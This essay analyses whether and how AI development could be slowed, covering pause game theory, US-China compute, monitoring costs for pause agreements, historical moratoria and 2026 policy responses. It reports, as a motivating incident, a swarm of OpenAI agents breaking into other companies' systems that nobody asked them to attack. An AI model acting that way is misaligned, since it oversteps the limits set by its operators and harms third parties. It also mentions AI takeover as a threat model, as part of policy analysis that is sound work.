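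These comparisons differ over whether the careful company is itself dangerous. In the example game, a company that stops alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 35%. If its rival is much more reckless, the chance might rise, because the reckless company is then certain to win. The strength of Alexander's case depends on whether careful companies would build much safer AI. If nobody knows how to align such a system, the case is weak, because good intentions would make little difference.

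Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, a frontier company announces that it has stopped its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It moves the staff to alignment and products. It can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a common definition, and work with other companies to strengthen it later. If the others do not follow, it resumes training.

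In the example game, a short trial pause might be a good bet for A. If B follows, A gets 45 instead of 30. If B ignores the pause, A resumes with its chance of winning down from 50% to 45%, and gets 27. A could gain 15 or lose 3, so the trial is worthwhile if B has at least a one-in-six chance of following.

A conditional pause therefore doesn't amount to surrender, as long as the trial is short compared with the company's lead. A company that is three weeks ahead cannot pause for two months and expect to still be ahead. But companies do seem able to survive short pauses. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause its training after its AI agents broke into other companies' systems in July.

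It may be harder to tell whether the others have followed. Irving doubts that companies would find it easier to promise "we will pause if you do" than simply to pause, because keeping the promise means acting on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies seldom do. A company that has already paused faces similar ambiguity when it decides whether to resume. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with much of Alexander's essay, accepts that an extreme form of SURA could damage the fallback plan. He is unsure, but thinks reasonable versions would probably help even that plan.

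### What the United States could afford

A government can end the dilemma among its own companies by imposing the same rule on all of them, but it then faces a similar dilemma with other governments. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue on Alexander's blog, an opponent keeps mistaking a proposal for a joint pause for one in which the United States pauses while China races ahead. The supporter eventually points out better objections, such as that China might refuse to join, or might join and secretly cheat.

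Most estimates put the American lead in AI research at a few months; the AI Futures Project puts it at four to eight. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the lead in compute matters more. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, a lead that Parrack measures in years. He assumes there are good safety reasons to slow down and asks whether the country could run AI research below its maximum speed, while continuing to deploy AI, without losing too much ground to China.

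The advantage for research is smaller than nine to one, because several American companies share the compute and because some research problems can't be fully split up and worked on in parallel. Parrack estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If the United States let China catch up, it could match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute. Or it could spend twice as much compute on research as China does, pull ahead again, and use the rest for safety and security.

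The United States would also have far more AI at work. Suppose it has nine units of compute, China has one, and each spends half a unit on research. The United States would have 8.5 units left for other uses, 17 times as much as China. Parrack argues that this compute could run several AI defenders for every AI attacker that China fields.

He also doubts that a lead of a few months is worth protecting no matter what. Rivals could erase much of it overnight by stealing a model's weights or by *distillation*, training their own model on another model's outputs. Slowing down would give American companies time to improve their security. Doing so might not even make them slower overall, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

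Parrack considers three objections. The first is that China might pool its compute when American companies cannot. If four American companies split the country's nine units of compute equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project using all of China's. The second is that export controls might fail, and a slower pace would give China more time to buy or make chips before AI reached the dangerous level. The third is that the United States might misjudge China's progress and lose its lead by accident. This risk seems hard to remove, because a government that deliberately keeps only a small lead needs good information about a programme that its rival may be hiding.

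Even if the United States can slow down without falling behind China, T_c might not move very far. If it slows until China catches up and then matches China's speed, AI reaches the dangerous level roughly when China would have reached it. The delay therefore depends on how fast China would advance with less American work to copy.

### Followers who copy the leader

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how much a follower slows down when the leader it copies has halted. The follower does its own research, and each month it closes a fixed share of its remaining gap with the leader by copying. Let *u* be the speed of copying divided by the speed of the follower's own research at the moment when the leader halts. If its own research continues at a steady speed,

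time to catch up ÷ original lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*.

A follower that copies nothing (*u* = 0) takes six months to make up a six-month lead. If it copies about four times as fast as it does its own research, it takes about 12 months, because copying slows as the gap closes.

Gan's main calibration, the numbers chosen to fit the model to certain targets, has a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. Copying provides 81% of the follower's progress at first. Gan calculated this share from the catch-up time, which he took from the AI Futures Project, rather than measuring it. In the simpler steady-speed version, with the same catch-up time, the share would be 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

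If copying is this important, one country can delay AI by more than the length of its lead. In Gan's calibration, the leader would normally take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to TED-AI. Suppose it halts at the start for three years while the follower carries on. The follower overtakes it after a year and then has nobody to copy, and its own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability. When the leader restarts, it still reaches TED-AI first, in month 39.6. The halt has delayed TED-AI by almost 22 months, but the leader is behind for much of that time. The delay is shorter than the halt because compute kept growing, so the leader needs less than four months to do work that would have taken 18.

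The leader could also slow down, since in the same calibration it would need only about 0.9% of its compute for capabilities research to stay ahead indefinitely. This supports Parrack's view that the United States has room to slow down, but the result depends on the same guess about how much China copies.

A country that wants more time can make copying harder. Halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months. Better security at AI companies may therefore help a slowdown as much as stricter limits on chip sales.

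Some rules, such as a ceiling on monthly risk, can also slow the leader mostly when AI is already very capable, so an unrestrained follower can catch up at the most dangerous stage. In Gan's calibration, one such ceiling lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raises the chance that either country's AI causes one from 80% to 97%. These percentages come from the calibration and are not estimates of the real risk. Gan chose the 75% as a target, taking it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

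### An agreement that becomes harder to keep

Two governments that both want to slow down could agree to pause together. Gan asks how long each would have to respond if the other broke the agreement. Suppose both stop improving AI but keep buying chips, so that their compute doubles every six months. The gap between their best models stays the same. But if the government that is behind starts cheating later, it has more compute for secret research and catches up faster. It would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two.

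Gan models the agreement by giving each country four possible payoffs. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other does not respond, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Without inspections, this is another prisoner's dilemma. With inspections, the other country may find out about cheating in time and restart, so the cheater gets only 1.0.

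Inspectors do not have to catch every cheat. If they have a 32% chance of discovering one in time, a country that cheats can expect

0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5,

which is no better than keeping the agreement. But as the catch-up time falls, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance of success, and this costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so it will not pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

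| Months since the pause began | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Is the agreement still worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

After 18.9 months, the cost reaches 1.5 and the follower could catch up in 6.9 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would want to pay them enough to do it.

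This date depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. The agreement lasts at least 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, but never starts if it costs twice as much. If a country needs two months to restart its research after discovering that the other has cheated, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. If both countries also do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it, a joint pause becomes safer and more valuable, and the agreement lasts 25.5 months.

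Agreements are harder when both sides have equal compute. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months at the start, and the agreement is never worthwhile at the original cost of monitoring. China may therefore become a more difficult partner as its chip industry improves, which is a reason to negotiate early.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and no evidence supports their exact values. The game also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the example of the three-year halt, the leader falls behind but still reaches TED-AI first, so cheating would not be worthwhile if only that milestone mattered. Monitoring just good enough to deter a rational government would still miss 68% of attempts in the time available, so a government that cheated out of miscalculation or desperation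 would probably succeed.

The game also uses milder risks than Gan's model of AI development, in which a race leads to catastrophe 80% of the time and a joint 12-month pause lowers this to 27%. These figures also come from the calibration. If Gan puts the model's risks into the game, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather fall behind than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone.

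The exact number of months therefore deserves little weight, but the reason for the decline is convincing. If both countries keep building data centres during a pause, the visible gap between their models becomes a steadily worse guide to how long each has to react. In Gan's equations the catch-up time falls only because compute grows, so an agreement that also stopped countries from adding chips would remove this cause. The five-year pause in Plan A would probably need either such a limit or much cheaper monitoring.

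### The growing power of hidden chips

Limiting chips would not address improvements in algorithms. Carlsmith points out that governments have leverage over compute, because AI developers need large amounts of it from a specific supply chain, but algorithmic research is much harder to monitor or prevent. As algorithms improve, any compute that escapes an agreement becomes more powerful, at least for people with access to the best methods. He thinks this could severely limit how long countries that distrust each other can keep up a pause.

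Suppose someone hides a data centre with 1% of the compute that a frontier developer uses today. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, the hidden data centre could do as much in a little over four years as the developer's entire compute can do now. By the end of a five-year pause, inspectors would have to find data centres about 1/240 as large as those they had to find at the start. But a pause would probably slow algorithmic research. If efficiency improved only 1.5-fold a year, inspectors would have to find data centres about an eighth as large, which might be manageable.

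How long a pause can last depends partly on whether governments can restrict research as well as chips. Carlsmith worries that a badly designed agreement could give authoritarian governments an advantage, since they may find it easier to cheat. He also sees a problem if countries want to do more than pause. To judge together whether a new system is safe enough to build, they might have to share algorithms and other secrets, and any country that was cheating could then run those algorithms on its hidden chips.

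## The record of attempts to delay a technology, AI included

Governments and scientists have held back valuable technologies before, sometimes for decades and sometimes without inspectors. Grace lists about ten whose development or use she thinks people have drastically slowed over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and a good deal of medicine. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against the common bacterium strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

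So people sometimes hold back from building valuable technologies. Whether they could also delay AI depends on how long such restraint lasts, who enforces it and how much anyone could gain by ignoring it. Four of the technologies on Grace's list differ greatly in these ways.

### Recombinant DNA and germline editing

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that might infect people. Nobody could punish a scientist who refused, but biologists seem to have complied everywhere. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with safety precautions, so the moratorium lasted about seven months. From 1976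 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, imposed detailed rules on the laboratories it paid for. It relaxed them over the next few years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

Some scientists had a lot to gain by going ahead. Two of the letter's signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had helped invent the technique, and patents on it later earned their universities about $255 million. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and several teams were soon racing to make insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team flew to a military laboratory in England for experiments that required the strictest containment. Researchers in San Francisco used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, though they said they destroyed the results and started again.

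The moratorium held, but it was short and covered few experiments. It also depended on a fairly small group of scientists, many of whom knew each other. Once there was money to be made, some of them began to test the limits of the rules.

Restraint on human germline editing has lasted longer. Germline editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way the child could later pass on, and the gene-editing tool CRISPR made it practical in the 2010s. Dozens of countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2015 the US Congress barred the country's drug regulator from considering applications to start one. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. By the end of 2025 nobody else had publicly reported doing the same.

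Grace finds this case notable because countries have mostly held back without an explicit agreement, even though she thinks the technology would make them more competitive. But that advantage would take decades to appear, since the children would have to grow up. Parents who want to avoid passing on a known disease can also usually have their embryos screened instead. Commercial interest may be growing. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

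### Nuclear power and biological weapons

Nuclear power was a large industry, and people slowed it for decades. American utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, and the national regulator approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Protesters, courts and regulators contributed to the delay, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. High interest rates and weak demand for electricity also contributed, so only some of the delay was deliberate. Germany went further and closed its last reactors in 2023. France, however, built more than 50 and came to get about 70% of its electricity from them.

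A country that gives up nuclear power can burn coal or gas instead, and it is no less secure because a neighbour has reactors. One country could therefore hold back for decades while others carried on. This offers little encouragement to people who want to delay AI, because T_c depends on whichever developer gets there first. By that measure, opponents of nuclear power caused no delay, because the first nuclear power stations had already opened in the 1950s.

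Biological weapons are the case with the clearest military motive. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop or stockpile them, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

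Nixon gave up fairly little, because the United States had nuclear weapons and his advisers doubted that biological weapons would be useful in battle. Grace also wonders whether such weapons aren't very useful. The ban may have helped keep countries from using them, but it did not stop a determined government from developing them in secret for nearly two decades.

### Whether AI is harder to resist

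One objection is that people held these technologies back only when they had little to lose by doing so. AI offers companies enormous profits and may offer governments a decisive military advantage. Planned spending on AI comes to $740 billion in a single year, and nobody planned to spend that much on editing embryos.

Grace replies that economic forces are weaker than people tend to think. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to develop it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Penicillin is a good example of a valuable technology that went undeveloped for a decade, but this happened because few people realised how valuable it would be, and that can hardly happen with AI now.

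She is more persuasive when she points out that people are tempted to build a technology only if they expect to benefit from it. If a superintelligence would probably destroy the world when its owner switched it on, a company would have no more reason to build one than to build a machine that spreads caviar on roads (her example). The incentive to build dangerous AI therefore depends partly on what people believe about the danger, and those beliefs could change after a bad accident. However, AI is very profitable before it becomes dangerous, and nobody knows exactly at what level that happens. Even a company that fears a catastrophe may keep racing because it expects its rivals to.

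AI is easier to control than the other technologies in one respect. Frontier AI needs large data centres, which are harder for a government to hide than a biological weapons programme inside an ordinary pharmaceutical industry. Carlsmith thinks political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, and notes many precedents for efforts on the necessary scale when political will is strong. He is more hopeful about regulation within countries than between them, though fairly pessimistic about both.

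The objection is mostly right about the strength of the incentives. None of the four cases combined a huge commercial prize with a military race and a need for every leading country to hold back at once. But a three-year delay to AI would be much shorter than the delays that opponents of nuclear power or germline editing won in some countries.

### Export controls

In October 2022, the United States began trying to delay AI in China by restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The chip designer Nvidia responded by making slower versions that the rules allowed, and a year later the government restricted those too. But in December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

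US export controls on chips have probably left Chinese developers with much less compute than they would otherwise have. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and had never been money. Parrack estimates that the United States now has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Some of that gap would exist without the controls, because American companies spend much more.

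The effect on China's AI models seems smaller. If compute grows 2.8-fold a year, as the AI Futures Project assumes, a ninefold advantage is worth about two years of growth. Yet the same group puts the American lead at four to eight months. Chinese developers make up some of the difference by learning from American models, and they have become good at using the chips they have. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of the slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China. Nobody can observe how good Chinese AI would be without the controls, so it is hard to say whether the controls have delayed it by a few months or more than a year.

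Even a long delay to Chinese AI would not move T_c if an American company is going to reach the dangerous level first. It would only lengthen the American lead, which American companies could use to be more cautious or to go faster. Amodei wants to use it for caution, and proposes that the United States coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping the export controls in place.

China may not find this attractive. Its government has condemned the controls as an abuse since they began, and it challenged them at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. A country that already believes its rival is trying to hold it back has reason to suspect a proposal for everyone to slow down. The two governments can still cooperate on some things. Amodei welcomed steps the White House took in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

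### Calls to slow down, from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, a nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

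No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, within four months. Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to use the time well.

In October 2025, the same institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but the chief executives of the leading AI companies did not. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement set conditions for ending the ban instead of a length of time, so the ban could in principle have delayed superintelligence for decades, but no government adopted it.

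By the summer of 2026, some of the calls to slow AI development were coming from AI companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that in June Anthropic asked developers to build a way to slow down or stop together, for use if AI started to improve itself faster than society could manage the consequences.

The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in July and now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. They wrote that industry and governments might need "the option to buy time", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Someone could support this request for the ability to slow down without wanting to slow down yet. Some signatories went further in their personal comments.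 Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

Amodei asked for an actual slowdown in September, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second was the incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

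He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators could make other promises more credible, though they would not slow AI down themselves. In the earlier example of two racing companies, each company had good reason to keep its promise to slow down only if its rival was likely to notice cheating in time. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

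His rivals quickly supported him, at least in public. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and that Musk agreed too. Google's AI leaders also backed a coordinated slowdown, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Most of the people who asked for a pause in 2023 had no power to carry one out, but by September 2026 the heads of several leading developers were calling for slower AI progress. Each of them could have slowed down his own company without making a public statement.

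### The response from Washington

Trump rejected the idea two days after Amodei's essay. He told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were warning about things that would not happen. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). Vice President JD Vance said the administration was concerned about AI but found it strange that companies were begging the government to regulate them, which he compared to a Trojan horse.

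The companies also wanted protection from antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court might find that an agreement to improve products more slowly does so. Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology and was the White House's "AI czar" until March, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without a suspension of antitrust law. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying they were asking the government to suspend that law "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed making companies get approval for their models. He thought product liability, which lets people sue over harmful products, and market pressure already disciplined the companies.

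Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted that the companies were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors.

The suspicion is reasonable, since a few large companies that agree to limit how fast they improve their products could also use the agreement to protect their profits. But Sacks was asking each company to act without an agreement, and as the previous section described, each may be willing to slow down only if the others do. If the government fears a cartel, it could set the limits itself, without any agreement among the companies, but Sacks and Trump opposed that too.

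The companies' legal risk depends on how much commitment a pause scheme requires. Lawfare discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and tells the others, who pause work on similar models until everyone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the antitrust risk is small, because a case under Section 1 requires an agreement. Irving's unilateral trial pause would therefore be legally safer than a contract between companies, even if a contract would do more to reassure them about each other.

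Within days, four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Their complaint is based on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the alleged harm was to paying subscribers. Whatever the courts decide, the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even informal talks about the pace of AI development.

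Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, disagreed with Trump and called for decisive action to slow AI development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% of Americans also said slowing it would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

### The White House Accord and Anthropic's own steps

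On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia ("super intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI). The one-page accord, described in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The companies also promised to work with auditors who would check whether AI systems behave as their designers intend, and to try to stop their AI from hacking into other systems.

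Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that it is not legally binding. Reuters reported in early December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by the end of January 2027.

None of these terms limits how fast a company may improve its models. Auditors could later help verify such a limit if companies or governments agreed on one, so the accord may make a slowdown easier. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks gave Trump credit for getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make AI more capable and independent, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding.

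Amodei published his second essay on 30 November. He still thought that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he proposed that Congress require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. He also wanted the law to limit how fast AI can improve itself and to regulate the pace of frontier AI development as a whole.

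Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators. He announced that the company would also try the 14-day waiting period on its new frontier models, and that it had postponed the start of its next large pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*).

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, had compared Amodei's first essay to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon and offering to slow down to 50. After reading the details, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been more accurate, and that the driver needed to stop. He is right that such a small reduction hardly helps if the edge is close. However, Amodei presented the wait as an experiment and a first small step, and he wants Congress to require a considerably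 longer one of 60 to 90 days.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, described in the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, but none has become law.

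The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This might make them more careful, but it would not necessarily delay T_c, because a company could build a dangerous model and use it for its own research while waiting for approval.

Of the proposals, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, addresses pace most directly. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If that delay applied to the limits and Congress passed the law in mid-2027, the limits would begin at the end of 2028. In the earlier example, AI would then be one year from the dangerous level, so halving the speed of progress would delay T_c by a year. If AI becomes dangerous before the limits begin, they would come too late.

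Congress may also not pass any of these bills soon. In a September analysis, Garekar described Congress as divided and inactive on AI, and thought significant legislation was unlikely before a major incident. Trump could veto a bill he saw as a threat to the American lead in AI.

### What has slowed AI so far

The open letters and petitions have had no measurable effect on the pace of AI. They may have had an indirect effect, since Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' petition and the accord's auditors resemble the evaluators he had proposed. But it's hard to tell whether the petition persuaded him or the summer's accidents would have done so anyway.

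Anthropic's postponed training run is the clearest case of a leading company delaying its own work to slow the pace of AI. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) treated the delay as the main news in the November essay. But Lifland estimates that the postponement and the 14-day wait together would delay dangerous capabilities by about a month at most.

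These steps do not seem to have hurt Anthropic much with investors. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh. Investors may like a company that looks careful, or they may have concluded that the delay was too small to matter. Either way, their reaction is a poor guide to what would happen if Anthropic announced a year-long slowdown.

Accidents have so far delayed OpenAI for longer than any promise has. Parrack estimates that forced pauses and other setbacks have delayed it by weeks to months. Such delays affect T_c less than they affect OpenAI, because its rivals kept working.

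Companies' investment decisions have sped up AI much more than attempts to delay it have slowed it. The big technology companies planned to raise their capital spending by about 80% in 2026, and by late October they had committed to trillions of dollars of future spending.

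## How the argument changes when the date can move

Attempts to slow AI have achieved little so far, but governments and companies could delay it for longer if enough of them acted together. The fourth premise of the deadline argument, that nobody can move T_c, is therefore false for them, but most of the argument holds without it.

### The argument without its fourth premise

With T_c open to choice, the argument runs:

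1. AI will reach the dangerous level at T_c, which depends partly on what people do.
2. Alignment methods good enough for such a system will be ready at T_a, which also depends partly on what people do.
3. If T_a falls after T_c, a catastrophe is likely.
4. People can bring T_a forward and delay T_c, and both have a cost.
5. So they should get T_a before T_c by the cheapest mix of hurrying alignment and delaying dangerous AI.

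The third premise is only about the order of the two dates, so it does not change. It supported faster alignment research when that was the only remedy available, and now it supports delay too. Somebody who agrees with Yudkowsky that a late T_a means almost certain extinction should be willing to make very large sacrifices for either remedy.

The cost of a delay includes the benefits of AI that people receive later and the political effort of getting rivals to agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra year costs more than the last:

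| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing alignment forward | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Delaying dangerous AI | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Closing a three-year gap costs 13 by speeding up alignment alone and 14 by delaying the deadline alone, but only 6 by speeding up alignment by two years and delaying the deadline by one. Each further year of either probably does cost more than the last. The first new alignment researchers can take up the most promising ideas, and later ones are left with worse ones. A few companies could arrange a short delay among themselves, but a long one needs a treaty.

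The old conclusion could still be right. If the first year of delay took 10 units of effort, speeding up alignment alone would be the plan that takes the least effort. But this would be a finding about how much effort each option takes, which people could check and argue about. The answer would also differ from person to person, since no amount of effort would let a single researcher delay the deadline by a year.

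Few people who want a delay would stop alignment research entirely, but some think the AI safety community should largely give up on technical work and campaign for restraint. Carlsmith disagrees with them. He thinks it is worth learning how to make AI safe even if alignment is hard, and he especially wants people to learn how to make AI systems that can safely do alignment research.

### Three ways a delay could affect alignment

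These calculations assume that a year's delay brings alignment a year closer to being ready in time. Whether it does depends on what determines the speed of alignment research.

Suppose alignment advances at a rate *r* and AI capability at a speed *v*. While capability rises by one step, researchers have 1/*v* years to work, so they complete

*r* ÷ *v*

units of alignment work. Halving *v* doubles this amount, provided that *r* stays the same.

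If *r* is constant, a year of delay is worth the same whenever it comes. *r* might be constant for mathematical work that researchers can do without any AI model.

But *r* might depend on how capable the current models are. Strong models may show kinds of misbehaviour that weak ones can't, and may be able to do some of the research. If so, a year spent with strong models is worth more than a year with weak ones.

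Alternatively, researchers may learn only when capability *grows*, because they learn something from each new model and then can learn nothing more from it. In that case *r* is proportional to *v*, and *r* ÷ *v* never changes. Researchers will have done the same amount of alignment work by the time AI reaches the dangerous level, however slowly it advances, and a pause gains them nothing.

The difference can be very large. In the earlier example, AI becomes dangerous at the end of 2029 and alignment is ready at the end of 2032. Suppose researchers complete one unit of alignment work a year with the weak models of 2027 and 2028, and five units a year with the strong models available from 2029. They will have completed seven units when AI becomes dangerous. If alignment takes 22 units, the other 15 will take three more years.

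A pause just before the dangerous level would therefore have to last three years. A pause in 2027 would have to last fifteen.

| What alignment research depends on | Pause needed in 2027 | Pause needed at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 3 years | 3 years |
| How capable current models are | 15 years | 3 years |
| Growth in capability | No pause is long enough | No pause is long enough |

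The same holds for slowing down. If developers halve their speed during 2029, researchers get an extra year with strong models and complete five more units. If developers halve their speed during 2027 and 2028, the delay is twice as long but researchers complete only two more units.

The AI Futures Project admits that a compute cap that stays at a constant percentage gains most of its time while AI is still fairly weak, which is the opposite of what the group wants. Suppose a cap delays T_c by a year, and nine months of that come while models are weak. Researchers would complete two extra units of alignment work, whereas a year's delay at the end would have given them five.

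### Early time and late time

Amodei's change of mind fits the view that progress depends on how capable the models are. In his September essay, he wrote that the question about a pause was always what people would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents, and could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that even one or two more years before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

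This is a good argument about experiments on misbehaving models, but people also need time for other work. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe that AI could cause, and alignment addresses only one of them, a takeover by misaligned AI. The others include a preventive war against a country that is about to win the AI race, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems that each do as they are told. Preventing these takes legislation, agreements between governments and changes in institutions, which stronger AI models can speed up only a little. For this work, six months in 2023 would have been worth about as much as six months now. Faster alignment research would do little to help with it, so the need for this work is another reason to combine that research with some delay.

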